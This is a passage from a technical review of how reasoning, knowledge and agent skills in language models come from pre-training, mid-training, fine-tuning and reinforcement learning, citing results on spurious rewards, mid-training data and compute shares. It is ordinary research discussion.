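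Loss was still an excellent predictor in the chess experiments, probably because Shen and colleagues' models all learned from the same kind of games, so their loss and coverage improved together. After SFT and before RL, pre-training loss explained 77% of the variation in pass@1 and 89% in pass@16. The higher figure for pass@16 supports the theory, because we would expect it if pre-training mainly makes correct answers available among many attempts.

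The theory has two gaps. Chen and colleagues proved their result for best-of-N sampling, and they write that the minimum conditions for RL are unknown. Also, no one can calculate coverage exactly for a model trained on web text, because the text's true probabilities are unknown, so developers have to use loss or another substitute.

### From small models to frontier models

In these experiments, earlier training affects how much RL can add, but the direction of the effect seems to vary. Zhang and colleagues found that RL added less as pre-training became more thorough, while Shen and colleagues found that more pre-training made RL more effective. The difference comes mainly from how much room a test leaves for improvement. On easy puzzles, Shen and colleagues found that RL also added little to their best pre-trained models, which already scored near the maximum. For the same model, better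 pre-training can therefore make RL look less important on an easy benchmark and more important on a hard one.

This is likely to hold for frontier models too, because RL needs some successes to learn from and some failures to correct. The specific numbers are much less likely to carry over. Shen and colleagues warn against treating theirs as predictions for language models. The best RL share for a tiny chess model was 32%, which is not evidence about how a frontier developer should divide its compute. Their chess models had a vocabulary of 81 tokens, needed no knowledge of the world and trained on puzzles with exactly one right answer. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, the boundary of pre-training lay exactly between 10 and 11 operations, but web text has no such boundary. A frontier model may also have thousands of times as many parameters and be trained with RL on many subjects at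 once.

The experiments also varied the amount of RL much more than its quality. Apart from the reward for correct steps, each study used essentially one RL method throughout, whereas developers improved their methods, practice problems and checkers between 2024 and 2026. If the chess formula roughly holds, a better base model would have raised scores in those years even if RL had not changed, and the same RL would have achieved more. Better RL could also have raised scores on an unchanged base model, and none of these experiments compares the size of the two effects.

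## How much do post-training gains depend on mid-training?

In small open models, mid-training often determines whether reinforcement learning (RL) works. Researchers began studying this in 2025, when they noticed that the same RL recipe sharply raised the maths scores of Alibaba's Qwen models but raised those of Meta's Llama models little or not at all.

*OctoThinker* compares how two base models with 3 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, responded to the same GRPO training on the same maths problems. Qwen's correct answers gradually grew longer, and its scores rose on everything from grade-school to competition maths. Llama typically wrote a final-answer box first and then repeated itself until it reached the 4,096-token limit. Its scores rose slightly on some tests and fell on grade-school problems.

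### Random rewards that raised Qwen's scores

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) found in *Spurious Rewards* that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved almost regardless of what the reward was for. The model solved 49.4% of MATH500 problems before they trained it with GRPO, changing only the rule for giving a reward between runs.

| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH500 (points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
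| The answer the model gave most often before RL | 27.1 |
| A common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Any answer, at random, half of the time | 21.4 |
| Any answer in a box | 13.8 |

The 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 improved substantially only when correct answers earned the reward. Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse with random rewards.

In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues trace the gain from random rewards to clipping, GRPO's limit on the size of each update. Without clipping, the effects of random rewards should cancel out, because GRPO compares each answer with the others in its group, and a random reward is as likely to make a good answer less probable as more probable. Suppose the limit stops a token's probability from rising by more than about 20% in one round of training. A token with a probability of 2% can then rise only to about 2.4%, but a token with a probability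 of 90% can never reach its limit of 108%. The limit holds back rare tokens more than common ones, so over many random updates the model becomes more likely to do what it already tends to do.

Even before RL, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code as part of its working in 65% of its answers, although it had no way to run the code. It got 60.9% of those answers right, compared with 28.0% of the others. RL with random rewards raised the share of answers with code to as much as 95.6%. Shao and colleagues also got part of the gain without training. When they made the model begin every answer with a statement that it would use Python, its score rose from 49.4% to 64.4%. The same opening lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct from 36.8% to 15.2%.

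In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) proposed the simpler explanation that Qwen had already been trained on the test problems. When they gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, it completed 54.6% of the problems word for word and answered 53.6% correctly. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On a set of problems released in May 2025, Qwen's completion rate fell to zero. Wu and colleagues then ran RL on newly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorised. Performance improved steadily with correct rewards, but random rewards produced no reliable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) builds on this explanation by hypothesising that such training makes Qwen retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning.

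A third explanation is that stronger models make fewer mistakes for a random reward to reinforce. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) supports this view and disputes that clipping explains the gains. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on flawed rewards, considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping settings.

The explanations are compatible, and each probably accounts for part of the gain. The size of the gain matters more than its mechanism for judging what RL adds. On MATH500, random rewards produced 74% of the improvement that correct rewards did, even though they contain no information about which answers are right. A large gain for a Qwen model on that test is therefore weak evidence that RL taught it any mathematics. But correct rewards had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's training data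 ended. The other rewards changed the score there by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

### When a model starts to respond

Qwen's training data are not public, so outsiders can't tell which stage produced these habits. OLMo 2's developers published copies of the model from throughout its training, and Mao and colleagues used them to find out at what point in training random rewards begin to work. They tested the model on newly generated arithmetic problems, which rules out memorised answers.

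At the end of pre-training, RL with correct rewards already worked very well, but random rewards added only 4.3 points on average. After the first 5 billion tokens of mid-training, random rewards added 26.8 points. Mao and colleagues then trained both versions of the model, from before and after this mid-training, on the same answers with the same random rewards. When the mid-trained version had written the answers, it gained 13.7 points on average and the other gained 2.9. Since both versions learned from the same material, the difference must come from what mid-training changed in the model.

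The effect was erratic, however. The 26.8-point average comes from eight runs, four of which ended between 59.0% and 77.5%. Random rewards raised the score by more than 10 points at only three of the twelve mid-training copies, and lowered it by 11.8 points at another. This may be why Shao and colleagues saw no such gain in the finished OLMo 2 base model.

In another test, Mao and colleagues replaced the maths questions used in training with random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs raised the score from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, no run scored above 23%. The best result from 32 random runs is partly luck, but the model could not have learned arithmetic from random tokens. It must have settled on a way of answering that it had already learned.

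### Making Llama respond to reinforcement learning

*OctoThinker* tests whether mid-training can make a model suitable for RL. It trained copies of Llama-3.2-3B on 20 billion tokens of different data mixtures, then applied the RL that had failed before to each copy.

The quality of the mathematical web pages mattered most. The copy of the model mid-trained on MegaMath-Web-Pro made large gains during RL, while the copy mid-trained on FineMath-4plus made marginal gains and went back to filling its answers with repetition. The two copies had differed only slightly on maths tests before RL, so those scores were a poor guide to how differently they would respond to it.

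The researchers then replaced about a tenth of the web pages with worked examples. Long examples, which included self-correction, raised the scores after RL but made training unstable, with sudden drops in accuracy. Short solutions made no difference until the mix also included about 1% of ordinary instructions and replies.

The final models were Llama models trained on 200 billion tokens at a constant learning rate, then on 20 billion more, rich in worked reasoning, as the rate decreased. After RL, they performed about as well as Qwen2.5 models of the same size. Llama had therefore failed to respond to RL because of what it had learned, not because of its architecture or number of parameters. Qwen may have got its advantage in a different way, since a developer could put similar data into pre-training.

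### IBM's scores after each stage

In *PRISM*, Runwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) extended the comparison to seven base models with 3 to 24 billion parameters. They gave each model about 27 billion tokens of mid-training on maths, code, science, chat and general web pages, then ran RL on most of them. The table shows results for 200 MATH500 problems that they kept out of RL, with eight answers per problem and a limit of 7,680 tokens per answer.

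| Model | Base model | After mid-training | After RL | Median answer length at each stage (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 2.6% | 43.1% | 64.6% | 158; 1,052; 1,188 |
| Granite-3.3-8B | 16.9% | 75.5% | 79.5% | 120; 2,254; 1,700 |
| Nemotron-H-8B | 66.6% | 61.6% | 83.0% | 452; 1,928; 1,780 |

Mid-training produced 94% of the total gain for Granite and 65% for LLaMA, but it lowered Nemotron-H's score. Runwal and colleagues suggest that long chains of reasoning at first interfered with the direct solutions that Nemotron-H could already produce, and that RL resolved the conflict. But the drop may be an artefact of this test, because the same mid-training raised Nemotron-H's MATH500 score from 49.5% to 76.6% in the paper's main evaluation, which used different settings.

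All three models began to write much longer answers during mid-training, and RL then changed the length much less. In DeepSeek's R1-Zero, answers grew longer during RL. So in the three models, some of the benefit of longer thinking, which people usually credit to RL, came from mid-training.

### What happened without mid-training

As a control, Runwal and colleagues ran RL directly on four of the base models. LLaMA-3.1-8B, Granite-3.3-8B and Mistral-7B improved somewhat on MATH500 and programming, but their AIME scores stayed near zero. Nemotron-H made moderate progress on AIME, possibly because its pre-training included more mathematics.

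For Granite, Runwal and colleagues found that mid-training followed by RL scored higher than RL alone by about 37 points in maths, 14 in code and 5 in science. Subtracting these leads from the scores with both stages gives the scores for RL alone, so the earlier two-by-two table can now be filled in with real numbers instead of invented ones. IBM Research's summary says that models with mid-training scored 29 to 42 points higher than models trained on the same data with RL, but in the paper 29 to 42 is the range of the final average scores.

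| Granite-3.3-8B | Maths | Code | Science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.0 | 2.1 | 22.6 |
| RL alone (approximate) | 14 | 4 | 47 |
| Mid-training alone | 48.8 | 10.6 | 29.1 |
| Mid-training, then RL | 51.3 | 17.6 | 51.5 |

In maths, mid-training accounts for most of the 42-point gain whether we count it first (about 40 points) or second (37). In science, RL accounts for most of the gain in either order, and RL alone came within about 5 points of mid-training followed by RL. The two stages clearly reinforced each other only in code, where RL added roughly 2 points to the base model and 7 to the mid-trained one. The paper's summary, "Mid-training is essential for RL", is too strong for these results.

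The choice of RL problems also put the base models at a disadvantage. Runwal and colleagues selected maths problems that the mid-trained Granite solved exactly once in 16 attempts. The base models would almost never have solved them, so they had few successes to learn from. Easier problems might have made RL alone look better. Runwal and colleagues acknowledge that choosing problems separately for each model would probably have raised scores.

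The full sequence also used more compute and far more worked solutions than RL alone. Zhang and colleagues made a fairer comparison, at equal compute, when they found the 10.8% advantage on synthetic problems, but their models were tiny.

Runwal and colleagues also compared how much each stage changed the models' parameters. In Granite, mid-training changed more than 90% of the parameters by at least 1%, while RL changed only about 4% by that much. The size of these changes depends on the learning rate and the length of training, so it isn't a reliable measure of how much the model learned. RL changed the base model's parameters by almost the same amount as the mid-trained model's, but the two models' scores afterwards were very different.

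### Whether later fine-tuning can catch up

If mid-training mainly supplies worked solutions, a model that misses them should be able to get them later. Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) tested this in *Front-Loading Reasoning* by pre-training four 8-billion-parameter models from scratch on 1 trillion tokens each. One model learned only from general text, code and mathematics. For the other three, questions with worked answers replaced 20% of the data. These came from a large, varied collection for one model, a small, carefully selected set with long reasoning for another, and both for the third.

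All four models then went through SFT on the small set. The model pre-trained without worked answers and the one pre-trained with both collections also went through RL.

| Average score after | No worked answers in pre-training | Both collections in pre-training |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 52.7 | 64.1 |
| RL | 37.9 | 56.7 |

The gap grew from 11 points to 19, although the tests after RL were harder, so scores aren't comparable between rows. On AIME 2024, the final scores were 12.3% and 45.2%. When Akter and colleagues doubled the first model's SFT, its average after SFT rose to 34.0, still below the 37.3 of the weakest of the other three models. They conclude that later fine-tuning can't make up for the missing data.

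The experiment doesn't fully support that conclusion. A fifth of 1 trillion tokens is 200 billion tokens of worked answers. SFT used 4.8 million examples, and even twice as many would match that amount only if they averaged about 21,000 tokens each. The leading models were almost certainly trained on much more reasoning data in total. The experiment shows that a modest amount of SFT can't replace a very large amount of similar data in pre-training. To find out whether timing matters, researchers would have to train two models on the same amount of reasoning data at different stages.

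The first model may also have lost some knowledge during SFT. Its average on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, two broad knowledge tests, fell from 47% after pre-training to 39% after RL, although the prompts differed. The model with both collections rose from 54% to 65%. Part of the final gap between the models may therefore come from damage during SFT, or trouble with the test format, rather than an inability to learn to reason.

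Adding the small set to the large collection made no difference to the average after pre-training (64.1 in both cases). After identical SFT, the model that had already seen the small set scored 51.0, against 46.7 for the other model. This lead doesn't establish a delayed benefit of early data, because the SFT data were that same small set and the leading model had therefore trained more on those examples.

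### Moving reinforcement learning earlier

Developers can move the training method, as well as the data, to an earlier stage. Tan and colleagues at Meta propose "thinking mid-training", in which a strong, already trained model inserts written-out thoughts between passages of ordinary documents. The new model first learns to imitate these thoughts. It then writes its own, and RL rewards those that a judge rates as useful.

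One study also used RL to continue the pre-training of a Llama 2 model with 1.4 billion parameters. At each step, the model writes the next 128 tokens of a document. A judge compares its attempts with the original text and with a finished model's rewrite of that text, and training makes the better versions more likely. At first, the model learns mainly from the original and the rewrite, because its own attempts are poor. The relative improvements over ordinary continued pre-training were 36.2% in factuality and 18.5% in safety. If researchers compared this model before and after post-training, they would attribute these gains to the base model, even though the gains came from RL and from the judge's own post-training.

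Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, go further and remove the change of method between stages. They use a form of RL that trains the model to predict the tokens of its own correct answers:

weight of a correct answer = 1 ÷ share of attempts that were correct

Wrong answers get a weight of zero. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, each correct answer counts four times, so easy problems don't dominate training just because they yield more correct answers. With this weighting, RL uses the same next-token loss as pre-training and SFT, and only the source of the text differs. The stages are then a schedule for how much of each kind of text the model sees and when.

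Song and colleagues compared training schedules using models with 124 million parameters. The training consisted of 20 billion tokens of general text, a fixed collection of solved puzzles, and RL on new puzzles. In the standard schedule, these three stages came one after the other. In the mixed schedules, the solved puzzles appeared in the last part of pre-training and often again throughout RL. Before RL, the best model with the standard schedule scored higher on puzzles of ordinary size than any model with a mixed schedule. After RL, the best models with mixed schedules scored higher, including on puzzles larger than any in training.

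The ordinary schedule gave higher accuracy at some intermediate compute budgets, and the comparison favours the mixed approach because it uses the best of many mixtures. With a larger model (0.76 billion parameters) and real mid-training data, mixing hardly changed maths accuracy but helped the model keep its general knowledge. When Song and colleagues later trained these models on coding with RL, the ones that had gone through mixed training overtook the others after starting behind.

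### What mid-training does

Mid-training adds ability of its own. Granite-3.3-8B's score on AIME 2024 rose from 0.5% to 37.2% before any RL, and RL then raised it to about 40%, so most of the model's competition maths ability did not come from RL.

The best evidence that mid-training also makes RL more effective comes from models that score about the same before RL but differently after it. Runwal and colleagues mid-trained LLaMA-3.1-8B with and without science data, then gave both versions the same RL, which included science problems. On GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, the version with science data rose from 21.0% to 36.0%, while the other rose from 19.5% to 24.8%. The gap between them grew from 1.5 points to about 11. Comparing the versions only before RL would have missed most of the science data's contribution, as it would have for *OctoThinker*'s two collections of web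 pages.

But much of the data that developers now use in mid-training is data they used to save for post-training. The mix that Runwal and colleagues used includes NVIDIA's Nemotron Post-Training dataset, along with reasoning traces and chat examples. Akter and colleagues also put worked answers in the style of SFT data into pre-training. Other models wrote many such examples, so mid-training can pass on the results of those models' post-training, as distillation during SFT can.

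Moving worked solutions from SFT to mid-training would make the base model look better and post-training seem to add less, even if the finished model scored the same. This complicates any claim that the earlier stages now contribute more to recent progress and post-training less. Experiments that use the same data at different stages, with equal compute, could show whether training on it earlier has a real benefit. Song and colleagues' puzzle experiments come closest, because every schedule drew on the same collection of solved puzzles. The best mixed schedules were ahead after RL, which suggests that timing matters, although the number of passes through the collection also varied between schedules.

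## Which abilities are learned at which stage?

Language models get most of their factual knowledge from pre-training and learn to follow instructions mainly in post-training. Reasoning and long agent tasks draw on every stage. Post-training will therefore tend to appear more important on a benchmark of maths or agent tasks than on one of factual questions.

### When a model can use a fact it has memorised

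A model can memorise a text perfectly and still be unable to answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed this in *Physics of Language Models* using 100,000 invented people. They generated a six-sentence biography of each person, with details such as birth date, university and employer. They then pre-trained small models on all the biographies, fine-tuned them on questions and answers about half of the people, and tested them on questions about the other half.

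The model answered 9.7% of the test questions correctly when it was trained on one biography per person, and 96.6% when it was trained on five that differed in wording and sentence order. None of the fine-tuning settings tested made up for having only one version.

The difference came from how the models stored the facts. After training on one biography per person, the model's activations revealed a person's employer only just before it appeared in the text, so the model had linked the employer to the preceding sentences and not to the person. After training on five versions of each biography, the activations revealed all six facts as soon as the name appeared. A question contains only the name, so the model needs a direct link from the name to the fact to answer it.

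The timing of the questions also mattered. When Allen-Zhu and Li mixed them into pre-training instead of saving them for fine-tuning, accuracy reached 86.6% even with only one biography per person. This is better evidence for an effect of timing than Akter and colleagues' comparison, because both of Allen-Zhu and Li's models practised on questions about half of the people, though perhaps not equally often.

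### Teaching new facts in fine-tuning

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested what happens when SFT includes facts that a model doesn't know. They asked Google's PaLM 2-S base model about each fact 170 times and counted the fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned copies of the model on different proportions of known and unknown facts and tested them on other facts.

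The model learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. As it did learn them, it got worse at answering the test questions. A simple formula fitted the results well:

accuracy (%) = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of all fine-tuning examples that are known facts the model has learned to answer, and U is the share that are unknown facts it has learned to answer. If half of the examples are unknown, a model that has learned only the known half would score about 40.6%, and one that has learned all the examples would score about 36.4%.

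The damage was much larger in the worst case, where one copy of the model trained only on unknown facts. When training stopped early, that copy correctly answered 95.6% of questions about facts that the base model had reliably known. After 50 passes through the data, it correctly answered 55.8%. Stopping early avoided most of the harm but left most of the new facts unlearned.

These experiments used models far weaker than today's, but the literature review in *The Future of Facts* (2026) still describes learning new facts through fine-tuning as slow and liable to cause hallucinations. A likely reason is that SFT usually presents a fact in one wording, while pre-training repeats it in many. The training method itself doesn't prevent a model from learning facts, since SFT and pre-training use the same next-token task.

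### Facts a model has stored but can't recall

*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. It counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it, and as known if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it, including reversed ones. For example, a model might be asked where a band played its first concert, and also which band played its first concert at that club.

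GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts but couldn't recall 25–33% without thinking first. Across the models, thinking recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that they couldn't recall directly. So most of the remaining improvement on well-documented facts has to come from better recall, which post-training can provide. The result is weak evidence about facts too obscure for Wikipedia.

Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reasoning*, used RL to improve recall directly. They rewarded models for correctly answering short factual questions without reasoning. They removed any test question about a fact in the training set, so RL couldn't have taught the answers. On the Natural Questions test set, RL raised Llama 3.1 8B from 30.2% to 46.4% and Qwen2.5-72B from 34.6% to 49.6%, while Llama scored 29.5% after SFT. Even before RL, the models could usually produce the answers that RL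 made reliable if given 256 attempts per question, though some may have been lucky guesses.

Questions that the model had failed 128 times in a row before training made up only about 18% of the training data, but RL on them alone produced about 83% of this gain, because the model occasionally answered them correctly during training. On SimpleQA, a much harder set of questions, scores stayed between 3% and 6% whatever the training method, because RL can't bring out facts that a model has hardly stored.

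Reasoning before answering may help models recall facts they would otherwise miss. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) reports that reasoning raised success on factual questions even when models had many attempts, partly because recalling related facts helped them recall the one they needed.

### Answers lost and gained in post-training

Average scores can hide changes in knowledge, because a model may forget one fact and recall another. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) therefore compares nearly 30 pairs of models question by question, before and after further training. It counts answers that went from right to wrong as losses and those that went from wrong to right as gains.

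Many of the questions were multiple-choice, so they also subtracted the changes that guessing would produce. For questions with *k* options:

losses from chance = (share wrong before ÷ (k − 1)) × share wrong after

Suppose a model answers 80% of four-option questions correctly before training and 70% after. If it guesses whenever it doesn't know, it got about 6.7% of all questions right by luck before training. It would get 30% of those wrong after training, which is 2% of all questions. Subtracting that 2% would reduce a measured loss of 15% to 13%.

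Harmon and colleagues class gains and losses as low (below 10%), moderate (10–20%) or high (above 20%). When developers trained a base model to reason, through SFT or RL, it made moderate to high gains in maths and logic. Losses were generally low, but moderate for general knowledge and high for questions about culture. Ordinary instruction tuning caused similar losses and smaller gains, and larger models lost less.

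After post-training, a model can get a question wrong that it used to get right, even if it still has the knowledge to answer it. Some models trained on code reasoning put their answers inside Python code, or replied with a number when the test required the letter of an option. Harmon and colleagues likewise attribute much of the gain from training base models to better instruction following. So their counts show which answers post-training changed, but not how much knowledge or reasoning ability it added or removed.

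### Tracing answers back to pre-training documents

Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, looked for the documents that had helped a model answer. An exact test would remove a document, retrain the model and see how the answer changed, which would be far too expensive for millions of documents. Influence functions estimate the result instead:

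1. The model answers a question. A program calculates how a small change to each parameter would affect the probability of that answer.
2. For each document, the program calculates how training on it would push each parameter.
3. It adjusts the document's effect for curvature, because the rest of the training data hold some parameters in place more firmly than others.
4. It multiplies the two lists of numbers, parameter by parameter, and adds up the results. A high score means that the document probably made the answer more likely.

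influence = g(answer)ᵀ × H⁻¹ × g(document)

Each g is a list of effects on the loss, with one entry per parameter, and H is the matrix that describes the curvature.

Ruis and colleagues scored 5 million pre-training documents by their influence on the answers of two Cohere models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual and 40 simple maths questions. The 500 most influential documents for a factual question contained its answer 55% of the time for the smaller model and 30% for the larger one, whose questions were more obscure. The most influential documents for a maths question almost never contained its answer, even though other documents in the sample contained many of the intermediate answers.

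The influential documents for maths often showed how to do the calculation. For questions about the slope of a line, the 100 most influential documents included a formula or code for finding slopes in 16 of 20 cases for the smaller model and all 20 for the larger. Documents that helped with one slope question also tended to help with others that used different numbers, while each factual question mostly depended on its own documents. This suggests that the models had learned methods in pre-training and weren't just repeating solutions.

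The study covered only easy maths and a small sample of the pre-training data. It left out the fine-tuning data, so it can't show how much reasoning came from each stage. Its method, influence functions, is also imperfect. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) trained small models with and without the sentences that taught a particular fact or grammatical pattern, then checked whether influence functions could find those sentences. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average but didn't always contain the fact or pattern. An answer's absence from the top-ranked documents is therefore only weak evidence that the model didn't learn from documents containing it.

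Removing data and retraining is more reliable. Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, trained small models on web text and arithmetic, including problems that multiply and then add, and tested them on problems that add and then multiply. Partway through training, they removed one kind of arithmetic data and continued. Without worked examples, the model solved none of the 200 test problems, compared with 148 when they removed the same amount of data at random. Without simple facts such as 88 × 2 = 176, it solved 126. The worked examples had the same format as the test, so the model may have lacked the format as well as the method.

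Code was unusually common among the documents that Ruis and colleagues identified as influential, and Lee and colleagues also found evidence that it is important. After the same arithmetic training, a model pre-trained on code solved 130 problems, while one pre-trained on web text solved 26.

A base model that is capable of using a method won't necessarily use it when it should. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) identified a direction in a base model's activations that is linked to backtracking, which means abandoning one approach to try another. Adding this direction to the activations of a reasoning model trained from that base model made it backtrack, but adding it to the base model's activations didn't. At least for this behaviour, pre-training supplied a representation that the model learned to use only in later training.

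### Learning to work as an agent

Until recently, developers taught models to work as software agents mainly through SFT on recorded runs, followed by RL, according to *daVinci-Dev* (2026). They now also use such recordings in mid-training. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes a model trained on about 300 billion tokens of these recordings before SFT, and *SWE-Universe* (2026) describes one trained on 500,000 successful runs.

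The most detailed comparison comes from NVIDIA. In *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training*, Singhal, Jennings and colleagues (2026) mid-trained two Nemotron 3.5 models on code repositories, records of code changes and agent runs, with the agent runs making up 10% of the data. They then applied the same SFT to models with and without this mid-training. In the tests below, an agent has to change a software project to make it work as required. DeepSWE has the longest and hardest tasks.

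| Model and test | Without this mid-training | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Lightning, SWE-bench Verified | 60.7% | 64.5% |
| Lightning, SWE-bench Multilingual | 55.8% | 62.8% |
| Lightning, SWE-bench Pro | 32.0% | 35.5% |
| Super, SWE-bench Verified | 72.9% | 74.3% |
| Super, SWE-bench Pro | 53.9% | 51.8% |
| Super, DeepSWE | 11.7% | 15.7% |

Mid-training helped on most of the tests, but the models could already do most of this work after SFT alone. Without mid-training, tripling the SFT raised the Super model's DeepSWE score from 6.4% to 11.7%, close to the 12.4% it reached with mid-training followed by the shorter SFT. Singhal and colleagues didn't test whether longer SFT or pre-training would have been a better use of the mid-training tokens.

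The benefit was larger when the agent had to work with unfamiliar tools. In an earlier experiment with Lightning, mid-training raised the average SWE-bench Verified score from 48.1% to 59.8% across six harnesses, the programs that give a model its tools and return the results. The same mid-training without the recorded agent runs reached only 49.9%. Mid-training also reduced the number of SWE-bench Pro attempts that failed because the agent filled its available context, from 91 of 2,193 to 13.

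The choice of harness, the software around the model, mattered even more than mid-training. Without mid-training, the same model scored 42.1% with one harness and 59.7% with another. Raschka lists the harness alongside pre-training and post-training as something that lets a model apply its knowledge. Some of the improvement in agent scores may therefore come from better harnesses.

RL can train an agent on whole tasks. During RL in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), the model makes 64 attempts at each software problem, using tools for up to 200 rounds per attempt and running tests to check its work. The paper also reports that RL on code repair without an agent's tools made the model a better agent, so part of an agent's skill is ordinary programming. When Singhal and colleagues ran RL for 20 steps, the mid-trained model kept its lead of about two points, but the run was too short to show how much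 RL could add.

Testing base models directly understates what earlier training contributes, because many of them can't reliably write a valid tool call. *Before They Can Solve* (2026) instead tested base models using recordings of successful agents. Across ten pairs of base and finished models, the base models' ranking on these tests nearly matched the finished models' ranking on SWE-bench. This suggests that much of the difference between agents exists before post-training, though developers with better base models may also have better post-training. Singhal and colleagues found that similar tests weren't precise enough to choose between mid-training recipes.

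Other models produced the recorded runs, so some of these skills may have first arisen during those models' RL. There is less evidence about work that lasts many hours, because Singhal and colleagues limited their agents to 200 or 250 rounds on SWE-bench.

### Following instructions and knowing when to stop

Post-training most clearly affects how a model responds to a request. Base models sometimes answer a question and then go on to write more questions, so Harmon and colleagues had to cut off the output after the answer. They also gave the models examples of the required format. SFT examples end where the answer ends, which teaches the model to stop there.

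SFT seems to contribute more to instruction following than RL. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) tracked a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model through post-training, using prompts whose instructions it had failed to follow early in SFT. How much each part of the prompt influenced the model's answers changed most during SFT and less during RLVR.

This ability takes little data to learn, as Raghavendra and colleagues found for formatting. Developers can also teach some of it in mid-training. In Singhal and colleagues' RL test, the mid-trained model broke the format rules in 0.03% of attempts, compared with 0.34% for the model without mid-training, although both had received the same SFT.

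### Which abilities drive benchmark gains

The measured gain from post-training can depend heavily on the mix of tests. Suppose post-training adds 5 points on knowledge tests and 40 on maths tests. The same training would raise the average score by 12 points if 80% of the tests were on knowledge and 20% on maths, but by 33 points if those proportions were reversed.

Recent gains on leading benchmarks probably come mostly from reasoning and agent tasks. Frontier models already store nearly all the Wikipedia facts that Calderon and colleagues tested, and even small models quickly learn a required format, so there is little room to improve on either. Scores on maths, programming and agent tests have had far more room to rise, and Harmon and colleagues found the largest post-training gains in maths and logic.

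This makes it harder to attribute most of the recent progress to one stage. If the gains had been mainly in factual knowledge, the evidence would strongly favour pre-training. For reasoning and agent tasks, earlier training supplies methods and examples, while post-training makes the model use them reliably and sometimes extends them.

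## How is training compute divided between the stages, and what does it buy?

Until late 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute to pre-train a model as to post-train it. By the end of 2026, according to one estimate, post-training takes more than half of all the compute at OpenAI and Anthropic, and pre-training takes 7%. A stage's share of compute doesn't equal its share of capability, because the improvement from each unit of compute differs between stages and changes as developers use more.

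### From 1% to more than half

The 100-to-1 ratio comes from Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). The table compares it with later figures, which count different things.

| Model or company | Post-training compute | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| Typical model before o1 | about 1% of pre-training | one model's final training run |
| DeepSeek-V3, December 2024 | 0.2% of pre-training | SFT and RL |
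| R1-Zero, January 2025 | 3.75% of pre-training | RL only |
| Grok 4, July 2025 | "at pretraining scale" | RL only, in an unstated unit |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, December 2025 | over 10% of pre-training | RL and distillation |
| Composer 2.5, 2026 | up to 85% of the total | all training after the open base model, including more pre-training |
| OpenAI and Anthropic, late 2026 | 55% of all compute | whole companies, including serving customers |

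V3's post-training took 5,000 GPU-hours, against 2,664,000 for pre-training, according to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). At the report's assumed price of $2 an hour, post-training cost about $10,000. But the 5,000 hours don't include the compute used to train the R1 models whose outputs V3 learned from.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* that R1-Zero's RL took 100,000 GPU-hours, so its 55-point gain on AIME came from a stage that used less than 4% as much compute as pre-training. They also report that OpenAI increased its RL compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3.

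xAI's *Grok 4* (2025) reports a similar jump. The company ran RL on its cluster of 200,000 GPUs, with more than ten times the compute it had used before. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4's training took 246 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips and cost $490 million in total, but xAI didn't publish how it divided that between the stages.

"Pretraining scale" could mean chip time or the number of calculations, and these differ a lot for RL because the model writes its attempts one token at a time, which leaves much of a chip idle. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume that chips reach 15–35% of their peak speed in pre-training. For RL, they assume 5–20% in the main text and 1–10% in the appendix. If RL is a fifth as efficient as pre-training and both get equal chip time, RL accounts for a sixth of their combined calculations.

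For *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), DeepSeek used RL to train specialist models in six areas, including mathematics, programming and web search by agents. It then trained one model on the specialists' outputs, followed by more RL. DeepSeek also continued pre-training on a further 944 billion tokens, which it counts separately from post-training. If DeepSeek's 10% figure refers to a pre-training run the size of V3's, the post-training budget for V3.2 was more than 50 times that for V3.

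Cursor built its coding model Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Cursor's *Composer* attributes 85% of the compute to additional training and RL. Some of that was continued pre-training rather than post-training. With the previous version, Cursor had found that lower pre-training loss led to better RL results, as Shen and colleagues found in chess. Cursor is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute.

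### What the company-wide figures include

The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that between early 2024 and late 2026, pre-training fell from 67% to 7% of OpenAI and Anthropic's combined compute, while post-training rose from 5% to 55%. Lambert reproduces the estimate in his slides.

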